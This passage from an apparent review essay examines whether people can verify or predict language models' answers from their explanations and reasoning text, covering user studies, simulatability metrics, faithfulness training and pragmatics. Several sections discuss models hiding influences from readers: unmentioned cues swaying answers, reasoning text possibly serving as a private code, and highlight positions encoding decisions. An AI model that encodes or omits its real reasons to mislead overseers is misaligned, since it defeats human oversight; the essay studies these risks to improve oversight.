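An earlier experiment found that more structure helped. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested 125 undergraduates at two American universities on solutions to grade-school maths problems, each four to seven steps long. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats:

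- ordinary text
- interactive text, which appeared one step at a time
- a code-like version, which tracked the value of each quantity
- a graph, in which lines connected each result to the numbers that produced it

The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, entered the number of the faulty step.

| Format | Right-or-wrong judgements correct | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
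|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students scored higher on both accuracy measures with each of the three interactive formats than with ordinary text, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Students also preferred the interactive formats and were most satisfied with the graph.

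The two experiments' results on structure may differ because the experiments changed different things. GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each of Lim and colleagues' formats, so the wording and the steps changed along with the structure. Zhou and colleagues kept the same steps and changed how they were displayed. Their interactive formats also put the problem beside the solution, summarised its numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. These features make it easier to compare a step with the problem, which the reader has to do to find the faulty step. A plan at the top of a solution, by contrast, mostly gives the reader more text to check. We can't tell which of the added features helped, because the three interactive formats shared most of them.

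The right-or-wrong scores have a serious weakness. Nine of each student's ten solutions were faulty, one for each type of error in the study, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The interactive formats may have helped students tell good solutions from bad ones, or only made them more likely to call any solution wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced test covering all nine types of error would have needed 18 solutions and tired the students. They could have balanced the test without adding solutions by using fewer types of error.

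The scores for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because a student who distrusts every solution still has to pick the right step. But each student saw only one correct solution, or about 30 per format, which is too few to learn much about false alarms.

Participants' times with the interactive formats did not differ significantly from their times with ordinary text, and times varied far more within each group than between groups. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for judgements, faulty steps and times, which is probably a copying error because three different sets of data would almost never produce the same figure. Their separate comparisons of each format with ordinary text do differ from one another, and they still favour the interactive formats on both accuracy measures.

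### Mistakes the model made by itself

Both experiments used planted errors. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) instead tested people on mistakes that a model had made on its own. He designed a format in which every step states its goal, premises and result, so that a reader can check the step without remembering the rest. Clicking on part of a step highlights the earlier parts it depends on.

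The participants worked with Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, on four grade-school maths problems. The model's first answer was right for two problems and wrong for two. If people thought an answer was wrong, they marked the step where they saw the mistake and wrote a correction, and the model redid the solution from that point. Schröppel recruited 122 people on Prolific and analysed the results of 80, after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text, which suggested they were using outside tools. Of those analysed, 37 used the new format and 43 read standard step-by-step text.

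| Measure | New format | Standard text |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| First answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Corrections that led to a right answer | 36% | 60% |

People rated the new format as significantly easier to use and more useful. They did worse with it on both performance measures, but neither difference was statistically significant. This gap between preference and performance is similar to the one Lim and colleagues describe, with clearer evidence for the preference.

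Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits of the new format. Self-contained steps have to repeat information, and the model's responses in the new format were about three times as long as the standard ones, though part of the difference was markup that readers didn't see. The two groups also read different solutions, so the mistakes in one set may have been harder to find.

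He measured whether a correction led to a right answer, which depends on the model as well as the person, and didn't report localization accuracy. The comparison also covers only people who recognised at least one mistake, who were 13 of the 37 who used the new format and 24 of the 43 who read standard text. More than half of the participants, 43 of 80, never correctly recognised a mistake in a first answer, although each saw two wrong answers to grade-school problems.

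Lim and colleagues' students, by contrast, flagged more than nine in ten faulty solutions. They had the advantage of seeing each problem six times, and the participants came from different populations. Natural mistakes may also be harder to catch than planted ones. Llama 3.3 solves about 95% of the problems in this collection, so its remaining mistakes probably come from problems that are easy to misread. A person may misread them the same way and accept the model's answer.

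### When readers cannot check the content

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that popular products such as ChatGPT often hide the model's reasoning steps, so ordinary users have no established way to inspect them. The study instead surveyed nine experienced users about how they diagnose errors. Even when the steps are visible, the problem may be too hard for the reader.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, created this situation on purpose, using maths, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates on Prolific, who knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, were correct. They earned 25 cents for every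 correct judgement, on top of a fixed payment.

The researchers randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw something different: the model's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, an after-the-fact argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote these arguments from the question and the answer alone.

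| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Corrected score | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 | not asked |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 | 64.0% |
| Case for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 | 83.0% |
| Cases for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 | 72.4% |

Because half the answers were right, the score corrected for guessing equals the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

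Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and after-the-fact explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the cases for and against an answer help people tell the difference. The table supports the claim about persuasion for the one-sided case, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. It does not support that claim for reasoning text, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who read reasoning text told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who read both cases.

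The groups made different mistakes, however. Reasoning text helped people accept right answers, while arguments for and against an answer mainly helped them reject wrong ones. An overseer deciding whether to approve something irreversible would probably prefer the arguments, even if overall accuracy were the same.

The researchers also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that reasoning text and after-the-fact explanations increased it compared with no explanation, but their figures show that both lowered it. False trust was 47.3% without an explanation, 43.9% with the one-sided case, 41.9% with reasoning text and 40.9% with both cases.

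False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. Suppose people judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Without an explanation, they would accept about 60 right answers and 54 wrong ones. With the one-sided case, they would accept 74 right answers and 58 wrong ones. False trust would fall from about 47% to 44%, but people would accept four more wrong answers.

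### How large are the effects?

Palod and colleagues compared every other group with the one that saw both cases, adjusting for differences between people and between problems. They report odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Compared with people who saw both cases, those who saw the one-sided case had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70), and those who saw no explanation had 0.72 times the odds of judging an answer correctly (0.53 to 0.97).

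These were the only two significant differences among twelve comparisons of people's judgements, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The direct difference in accuracy between two-sided explanations and no explanation was 7.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The odds ratio for accuracy between reasoning text and two-sided explanations was 1.01, which is practically no difference. The experiment gives some reason to prefer two-sided explanations to one-sided ones, but hardly any to prefer them to reasoning text.

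It's also unclear why a case against the answer would help somebody who can't check it. In one problem, the model evaluated an integral correctly, and the case against its answer only listed mistakes it might have made, such as a sign error that would have led to another of the options. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether the model made any of them. The case against may help because it's more specific when the answer is wrong, or because reading it slows people down. It's less likely that it just makes people more suspicious, since people who saw the cases for and against also accepted slightly more right answers than people who saw no explanation.

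### Feeling informed

After each problem, people who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said it did 83.0% of the time for the one-sided case, the highest rate, and 56.5% of the time for the reasoning text, the lowest. But the one-sided case couldn't describe how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer, because the model that wrote it had never seen R1's reasoning.

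People who disliked the reasoning text may have been noticing signs of a wrong answer. When people found the text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, but when they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. This is possibly because R1 wrote longer or more confused text on problems it got wrong, so difficulty in following the text was a warning sign. A tidy summary could remove that sign. Among people who found the summaries helpful, accuracy was 57%, about the same as with the full text. Among those who didn't, it was 58%, compared with 67% for the full text.

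Being able to check an answer affected people's accuracy more than any explanation did. Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew how to solve the problem. In the group that saw no explanations, people judged 80% of answers correctly when they said they knew the solution immediately, and 47% when they said they couldn't solve the problem. With an explanation, accuracy on problems people said they couldn't solve was between 51% and 59%. These figures are rough, because each group made about 200 judgements, split among three levels of knowledge, and people who know the solution to one problem may also be better at judging others. Still, the gap suggests that overseers might gain more from solutions they can check, which prover-verifier training tries to produce, than from better arguments about solutions they can't check.

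## Predicting the model's other answers from its explanation

People may call an explanation helpful even when they learned nothing about the model from it, as they did with the one-sided arguments that DeepSeek-V3 wrote without seeing R1's reasoning. A stricter test is to ask them what the model would answer if part of the question changed. Someone who understands that a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's income should be able to predict its decision if the income were higher. Researchers can then give the model the changed application and check the prediction.

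*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predict the output for a changed version of the input. Forward simulation can easily fail as a test because the explanation may reveal the output. LIME's explanations, for example, include an estimate of it.

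### Scoring the predictions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 said that a BLT (a bacon sandwich) is hard to get in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it isn't.

Suppose we ask the model ten questions, each about whether something is hard to find in Casablanca. Only the pork belly answer below is real.

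| Subject of the changed question | Reader's prediction | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ham, pepperoni, bacon, pork dumplings, pork sausages | Yes | Yes |
| Pork belly, pork chops | Yes | No |
| A chicken sandwich, a cinema, a parking space | None | Not counted |

Precision is the share of changed inputs on which the reader's prediction matches the model, counting only those for which the explanation licenses a prediction:

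precision = predictions that match the model / changed inputs with a prediction

Here it is 5/7, or about 71%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the corrected score is about 0.43.

The chicken sandwich is a debatable case. The explanation doesn't imply that it is easy to find, but a pragmatic listener might predict so, since GPT-4 would presumably have mentioned any other reason why sandwiches are scarce. Chen and colleagues told readers to predict only what the explanation implied, using common sense, because readers otherwise disagreed about which questions it covered. Even with this rule, readers agreed only moderately.

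An explanation can have high precision because it covers very little. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the changed inputs an explanation covers. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" covers more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork". In their data, general explanations were no more or less precise than narrow ones.

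Open-ended tasks such as summarization are harder to score because readers can't predict the exact wording of the output. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) counts a prediction as right if the model's output falls within the range the reader expected. It leaves out inputs for which the explanation hardly narrows that range.

### Early tests with people

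Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two classifiers, one that judged whether a film review was positive and one that judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first predicted the outputs without explanations, then saw explanations from one of five methods and predicted the same outputs again.

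The classifiers were wrong on half the inputs, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the right answer. In the forward test, the explanations were for inputs that weren't in the test, so they couldn't reveal the outputs. Students also had to make a prediction every time, so a method couldn't score well by covering only a few easy cases.

Across 2,166 responses, only two improvements were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. Explanations that showed the most similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by almost 10 points, from about 63%. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, partly on the same responses, so one of these results could easily be due to chance. They also had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so practice might account for some of the improvement.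 It can't have helped much, though, because most methods changed accuracy very little.

An explanation can name a cause and still be useless for predicting the model's other answers. In one case, a review described "a bittersweet film", and the classifier judged it positive. According to an explanation method called Anchor, the word "bittersweet" was enough to make that judgement very likely. When three words were changed, including "bittersweet", the classifier switched to negative. Students couldn't have predicted this from the Anchor explanation, because it only covered reviews that contained "bittersweet".

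The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. Their ratings had no clear relation to whether they predicted the model's answers correctly, though the study was too small to rule out a modest one.

Chen and colleagues tested explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for their own answers to general-knowledge questions. Language models wrote ten changed questions for each explanation, and three Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying exam judged which answer the explanation implied. Precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. On a second task, in which the models chose which of two replies people would prefer, precision was between 85% and 93%, but GPT-4 rather than people judged what the explanations implied.

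To check that the method could detect bad explanations, the researchers also made a model argue for the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

The 77% to 84% is weak evidence that the explanations helped. The models answered about 76% of the original general-knowledge questions correctly. If they did equally well on the changed questions, a reader who knew all the facts and ignored the explanations would have matched about 76% of the models' answers. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation.

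They compared precision with people's plausibility ratings of the explanations and found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.02. They conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make them more useful for prediction. Different raters' plausibility scores correlated at about 0.38, so disagreement between raters alone doesn't explain a result so close to zero. But each explanation's precision was based on only about six questions, and the resulting noise could also hide a weak correlation.

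### Explanations from newer models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did measure how accurate predictions were without the explanation, but it used language models as the predictors. The study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a real person's record and asked, for example, whether that person had heart disease. The second question in each pair usually described another real record that differed in at most two details. Five language models predicted the tested model's second answer, with and without its explanation of the first.

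The researchers report the improvement as a share of what was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the increase in a predictor's accuracy divided by the largest increase possible. The formula is the same as the correction for guessing, except that it uses accuracy without the explanation in place of chance. A predictor that improves from 75% to 83% has a gain of 0.08 / 0.25, or 32%. Explanations improved accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

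Much of this benefit remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain was 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with the replacements. The difference was statistically significant for every family of models, and they interpret it as evidence that models have information about themselves that outside observers can't get. But the replacements provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so the predictors mostly learned why a model might give that answer, and only a little about why this particular model did.

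For the models with listed results, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

An explanation can also improve predictions of a model's answers by giving information about the task rather than the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict how three small models would answer questions about short passages. The small models' reasoning text improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations they wrote after answering improved it by only 3 to 4. But Llama 3's reasoning text also improved predictions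 of the other two models by 18 points on average, compared with 24 for Llama 3 itself. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information that wasn't specific to Llama 3. In one case, the reasoning text included the fact that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, which settled the follow-up question about when that office was founded.

Predictions are harder when the cause is less obvious. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched models' responses to ordinary user conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers a piece of code could return. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

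Language models, mainly Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read internal activity, including natural language autoencoders, didn't help. Their output almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Nobody knows how accurate these predictions could get, since some of the effects may be impossible to foresee without running the experiment.

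All of these predictors were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to changed yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. GPT-4 is an old model, and explanations from today's models might help people more. But an overseer who gained this much confidence and so little accuracy would be worse off in many situations.

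Some volunteers found a rule in the explanation and applied it to the new question, which predicted GPT-4's answer correctly when GPT-4 followed the same rule. Others were distracted by a persuasive detail. One of them read GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that it would call police work dangerous.

The language models in the same study gained far more than the volunteers, about 30 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. The models could decline to predict, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. On questions with two possible answers, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, which is weak support for using one in place of human readers.

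### Training explanations on a simulated reader

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning text from which another language model could predict their answers. In the main version, the training works as follows:

1. The researchers add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers.
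2. The model answers the question with and without the cue.
3. The simulated reader sees the reasoning text written with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning text, up to ten times, until the reader predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the texts that led to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely.

The researchers don't penalise the model for following the cue, only for reasoning text that misleads the reader about whether it did. Their score is

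√(share of influential cues detected × share of harmless cues recognised as harmless)

A reader who never suspects a cue scores 0, even if cues seldom matter. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four question sets. On one set, the reader detected 12% of influential cues before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. A second simulated reader, which was given the answers but not the reasoning text, hardly improved, so the reasoning text must have become more informative. In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat their husband's donut and suggested that it wasn't. The trained model wrote that it would have answered "Yes" but would adjust its response to the user's view.

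The benefit was much narrower than these scores suggest. When the researchers trained on varied changes to the question instead of cues, the reader's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four collections, the reader without the reasoning text improved too, so the model's answers had become more predictable without its reasoning becoming more informative. Training on cues that favoured an answer raised the score for cues against one only from 53 to 57. The models may have learned to mention a particular kind of remark, which is useful, but not to report their reasons in general.

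Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain the unexpected behaviours. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about which edits would matter were often wrong. Training models just to answer whether an edit would change their behaviour worked better. However, a different model trained on the same examples predicted just as well, so this experiment gave no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported.

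Neither group tested its trained explanations on people, who may draw different conclusions from them than the simulated readers did.

### Is it the explanation or the reader?

A reader can predict a model's answers well without using its explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave small language models only a description of a classification task and the names of the classes. On several datasets, these predictors matched more than 70% of a classifier's outputs, although the classifier was wrong on half the test items. Always giving the right answer would have matched only 50%, so the predictors must also have matched more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Even when a test has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, researchers therefore still need to measure how well predictors do without explanations.

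Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" stops predictors from solving the task themselves, but it creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues made a dummy explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for, and it beat every genuine method. The bird descriptions had a similar problem, because a listener could recover the classifier's prediction from them without learning its cause. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of dummy explanation in every such test, using several predictors, and choosing more items that the classifier gets wrong.

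Wrong predictions are just as ambiguous, because either the explanation or the reader may be at fault. Asking several readers what the explanation implies, before comparing their predictions with the model's answer, can help show which. If the readers agree with each other but not with the model, the explanation is probably at fault. If they disagree, the explanation may be unclear, or some of them may have misread it. When all five of the language models that Mayne and colleagues used as predictors were wrong, the explanation is more likely to be at fault, though the models could have misread it in the same way.

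The model may also give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions many times and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always named the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor would have achieved 78% of the possible improvement, compared with 36% for explanations. Random variation therefore accounts for some of the errors but not most.

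A reader can understand an explanation and still mispredict the model's other answers if the two don't share the same background assumptions. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains an answer by claiming that omnivores can use chopsticks. Readers who know that pigs are omnivores will expect it to answer that pigs can use chopsticks. But if the model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, it will answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. The reader and the model then lack the common ground that the RSA model assumes.

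Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a model denies loans to retired people, but its explanations cite age. A reader will predict its decisions correctly as long as the older applicants in the test are retired and the younger ones aren't. To expose the error, the test has to include older people who still work and younger people who have retired. An overseer who only predicts decisions about typical applicants might never notice the error, but one who tried to correct the model by hiding applicants' ages would leave the real cause in place.

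## Where the assumption of a rational, informed listener fails

The pragmatic listener in the RSA model finds the target by reasoning about why the speaker chose one word over another, so she has to know what kind of speaker produced the words. A developer who trains explanations against a listener model also has to know what kind of reader will use them. An overseer may treat a system as a careful speaker when it isn't choosing its words for her, and a developer may train explanations for readers who reason more deeply or know more than the real ones.

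### A careful listener and a careless speaker

In the game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, a listener who hears "blue" from a careful speaker (α = 4) can be about 89% sure that the target is the blue square. But if the speaker is a system that picks any true word at random, it says "blue" equally often for the blue square and the blue circle. A listener who still assumes a careful speaker will be about 89% sure that the target is the blue square but will be right only half the time.

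Over the whole game, this listener picks the target 67% of the time but expects to be right 93% of the time. A literal listener, who guesses whenever a word fits two objects, also picks the target 67% of the time and correctly expects that rate. The wrong assumption doesn't make the careful listener less accurate here, but it makes her far too confident.

Reading meaning into a random speaker's choice of word lowers the listener's accuracy if it leads her to override something she knows. Suppose the blue circle is twice as likely as the blue square to be the target. When the random speaker says "blue", the listener should pick the circle, which would be right two-thirds of the time. If she instead reads meaning into the word, she becomes 81% sure that the target is the square and is right a third of the time.

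One fix is for the listener to allow for a careless speaker. She averages over careful and careless speakers, weighting each kind by how likely she thinks it is.

| Her belief that the speaker is careful | How often she expects "blue" for the circle | How sure she is of the square after "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 28% | 64% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

The listener can also learn from mistakes. If she is 90% sure that the speaker is careful and then finds out that "blue" meant the circle, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence to 51%, because a random speaker is 8.5 times as likely as a careful one to call the circle "blue".

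Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, found that listeners interpret the same ambiguous message literally or pragmatically depending on how competent and cooperative they think the speaker is. In two kinds of experiment, listeners quickly adapted to particular speakers, but they differed in how they adapted, partly because they started with different beliefs and partly because some more readily applied what they had learned about one speaker to another. Scontras and colleagues describe versions of the RSA model that include such doubts, with a listener who is unsure what the speaker knows, what question the speaker is answering, or whether the speaker is trying to inform or to be polite.

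People need feedback to learn how far to trust a system's explanations. An overseer who sees an agent delete the wrong backup will read its next message more warily. But someone who misreads a heatmap or picks the wrong sentence in a reasoning text usually never finds out, so she can go on believing that the system communicates carefully, however often she misunderstands it.

Distrusting explanations in general would also lead to mistakes. At α = 4, a listener who interprets a careful speaker literally finds the target 81% of the time instead of 96%. It would therefore help overseers to know whether a developer trained a system's explanations for a listener, and for what kind.

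### Overhearing a calculation

People are used to speakers who choose their words for a particular listener. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, argue that speakers choose a description that lets a particular addressee identify the target using their common ground, meaning what the two of them share. Some common ground comes from belonging to the same communities. Two strangers who discover that they both work at the University of Illinois can talk about "the stadium" without further explanation. The rest comes from what they have said or seen together. A system may share a lot of public knowledge with its reader, but, as Feng and Tan concede, nobody can be certain that a person and an AI system have any common ground.

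People who overhear a conversation are at a disadvantage. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) cites Schober and Clark's 1989 study as evidence that overhearers understand differently from participants, who actively build a shared understanding while overhearers only receive the result. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) found that speakers seem to recognise this, treating a partner who had only listened to an earlier conversation much like a newcomer.

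A person reading reasoning text is in a worse position than an overhearer, because the text isn't part of a conversation. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers the analogy of a person solving a problem written on a whiteboard, who every ten seconds forgets everything since entering the room. Before each reset, the person can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down results they needed later, leave out most of the working, and use abbreviations only they could understand. An outsider who read the board as an explanation could easily misinterpret it.

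A language model works in a similar way. If S₀ is the user's input and M(S) is the token the model produces after reading the sequence S, each round of computation is

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means "followed by". The model does a limited amount of computation per round, and everything it passes on to the next has to be recoverable from the tokens. (Models do store some intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute these from the tokens.) On this view, reasoning text is a stored state that lets the model continue its work. Its only intended user is the same model a moment later.

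Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, to illustrate what a reader can get wrong. Each number depends on the ones before it. A program could calculate the sixth by writing out the first five, but that list doesn't show how the program got 42. Another program could calculate two numbers per round and write down only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. A reader who took that for the whole calculation would be assuming that the text is complete, the first of two errors that Levy and colleagues describe.

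The second error is to assume that the model uses words as we do. A third program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and calculate the answer just as well. Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise be a code for something else.

The example shows that such a code is possible, but not that models use one. Levy and colleagues raise the possibility that learning from huge amounts of ordinary language pushes models to use words with their normal meanings. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment with invented facts is also hard to reconcile with a fully private code, since replacing one written word with another usually changed the answer as the new word's ordinary meaning implied. Levy and colleagues cite their earlier finding that readers identified the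 causal sentence only 29% of the time, but that doesn't tell us whether the model used the words in an unusual way or the text left out what readers needed.

Incompleteness seems the more pressing problem, because people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. When Alice said "Because you were late", Bob concluded that the forgotten birthday didn't matter. Suppose a hint influences half of a model's answers, and the model never mentions a hint that had no influence. If an explanation doesn't mention the hint, a reader who thinks the model mentions influential hints 90% of the time will put the chance of influence at only 9%. If the model actually mentions them 25% of the time, the chance is 43%.

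The fix is to treat an omission as evidence only if somebody has measured how often the model mentions things that influenced it. Hase and Potts found that training can raise that rate for particular kinds of hint. Developers could also train models to write reasoning text for a human reader, but Levy and colleagues see a conflict. The same tokens would have to store what the model needs and describe what it is doing, and the best text for one purpose may be bad for the other. A separate explanation written afterwards avoids this conflict and can suit its audience, but its writer may not know how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek-V3, for example, wrote persuasive arguments without seeing R1's reasoning.

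### Highlighted words and the intentions people see in them

A highlight marks some words of a text as important. To guarantee that a highlight is faithful, some researchers split a classifier into a selector that picks the words and a predictor that makes the decision. Because the predictor sees only the selected words, researchers usually accept the highlight as a faithful explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that highlighting the words a classifier actually used isn't enough, because people also read an intention into the choice of words, which the paper calls social attribution. People tend to see a highlight as something a human might produce, either a summary made before reaching a decision or evidence for a decision already made. A two-part classifier, which selects words and then predicts from them alone,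 doesn't guarantee that its highlights serve either purpose.

In one of their invented examples, a film review mentions Iran and expresses disappointment at the film's length. The selector has learned that "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, so it effectively classifies this one as negative, then passes on only the word "disappointed", which is enough for the predictor to output "negative" too. The highlight is faithful in the usual sense, since the predictor received no other input. But a reader would conclude that the classifier had simply misread "disappointed", when changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the prediction.

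The selector could also use the pattern of highlighting as a code, for instance by marking words near the beginning for one answer and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the patterns contained such information by training a separate classifier to predict the original classifier's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On news articles in four categories, it was right between 35% and 42% of the time for three highlighting methods, compared with 25% for random guessing. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one method and 54% for another, compared with 50% for random guessing. For one method on medical texts, it did no better than chance.

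Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results don't prove that any predictor used the pattern. The pattern could have arisen without a code, for example because informative words appear earlier in some kinds of news story than in others. But the results do show that the design doesn't prevent a code.

They propose making the decision in a different order:

1. The predictor reads the whole text and decides.
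2. The selector picks words to support that decision.
3. The predictor reads only those words, to verify that it reaches the same decision.

The highlight is now evidence for a decision the classifier has already made, which is what many readers would assume it to be. This also avoids the loss of accuracy that often occurs in two-part classifiers when the predictor sees only part of the text.

The design guarantees, without any need for an experiment, that the marked words alone would have been enough to produce the verdict, but not that they caused it. In the film example, the predictor might classify the whole review as negative because of "Iran" and reach the same verdict from "disappointed" alone. The highlight would pass the check, but a reader who took "disappointed" to be the cause would be wrong.

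Many sets of words would usually pass, so the selector also needs to know what the reader is asking. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people normally want to know why one thing happened rather than another. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank something, but not why he chose water over tea. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore select words that explain why the classifier preferred its answer to a particular alternative. A reader with a different alternative in mind may misinterpret even a well-chosen highlight.

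### Readers who reason and know less than expected

A system that chooses its words for a reader can still misjudge how the reader will interpret them. Franke and Degen's 2016 paper *Reasoning in Reference Games* reported that people differ in how deeply they reason about the speaker in reference games, with some behaving more like the literal listener and others more like the pragmatic one.

Mayn found that certain visual features of the pictures used in this and several related studies let people choose the right one without reasoning about the speaker. After the last round, Mayn had asked participants to explain their strategy, sorted the explanations into types and compared them with the participants' choices. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of deep reasoning than it seemed, and some participants who appeared to be pragmatic listeners may not have been.

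A version with coloured geometric shapes was less prone to this problem, and Mayn used it in later experiments. People who were better at logical reasoning or at working out what others think scored higher, while working memory made no difference. Professional overseers might therefore reason more deeply than the average crowdworker if their employers select for these abilities, but a developer can't assume that all of them will.

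A listener model can include both kinds of reader. Suppose 40% of readers are literal and 60% are pragmatic listeners who assume α = 4. For a speaker who says "blue" and means the blue square, the average probability that a reader gives to the square is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.89 = 0.74

Saying "blue square" raises this to 1 for both kinds of reader, at the cost of an extra word. In the speaker's equation, the longer phrase is better if the extra word costs less than the gain in log probability:

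| Readers | Extra word is worthwhile if its cost is below |
|---|---|
| All pragmatic | 0.11 |
| 40% literal, 60% pragmatic | 0.31 |
| All literal | 0.69 |

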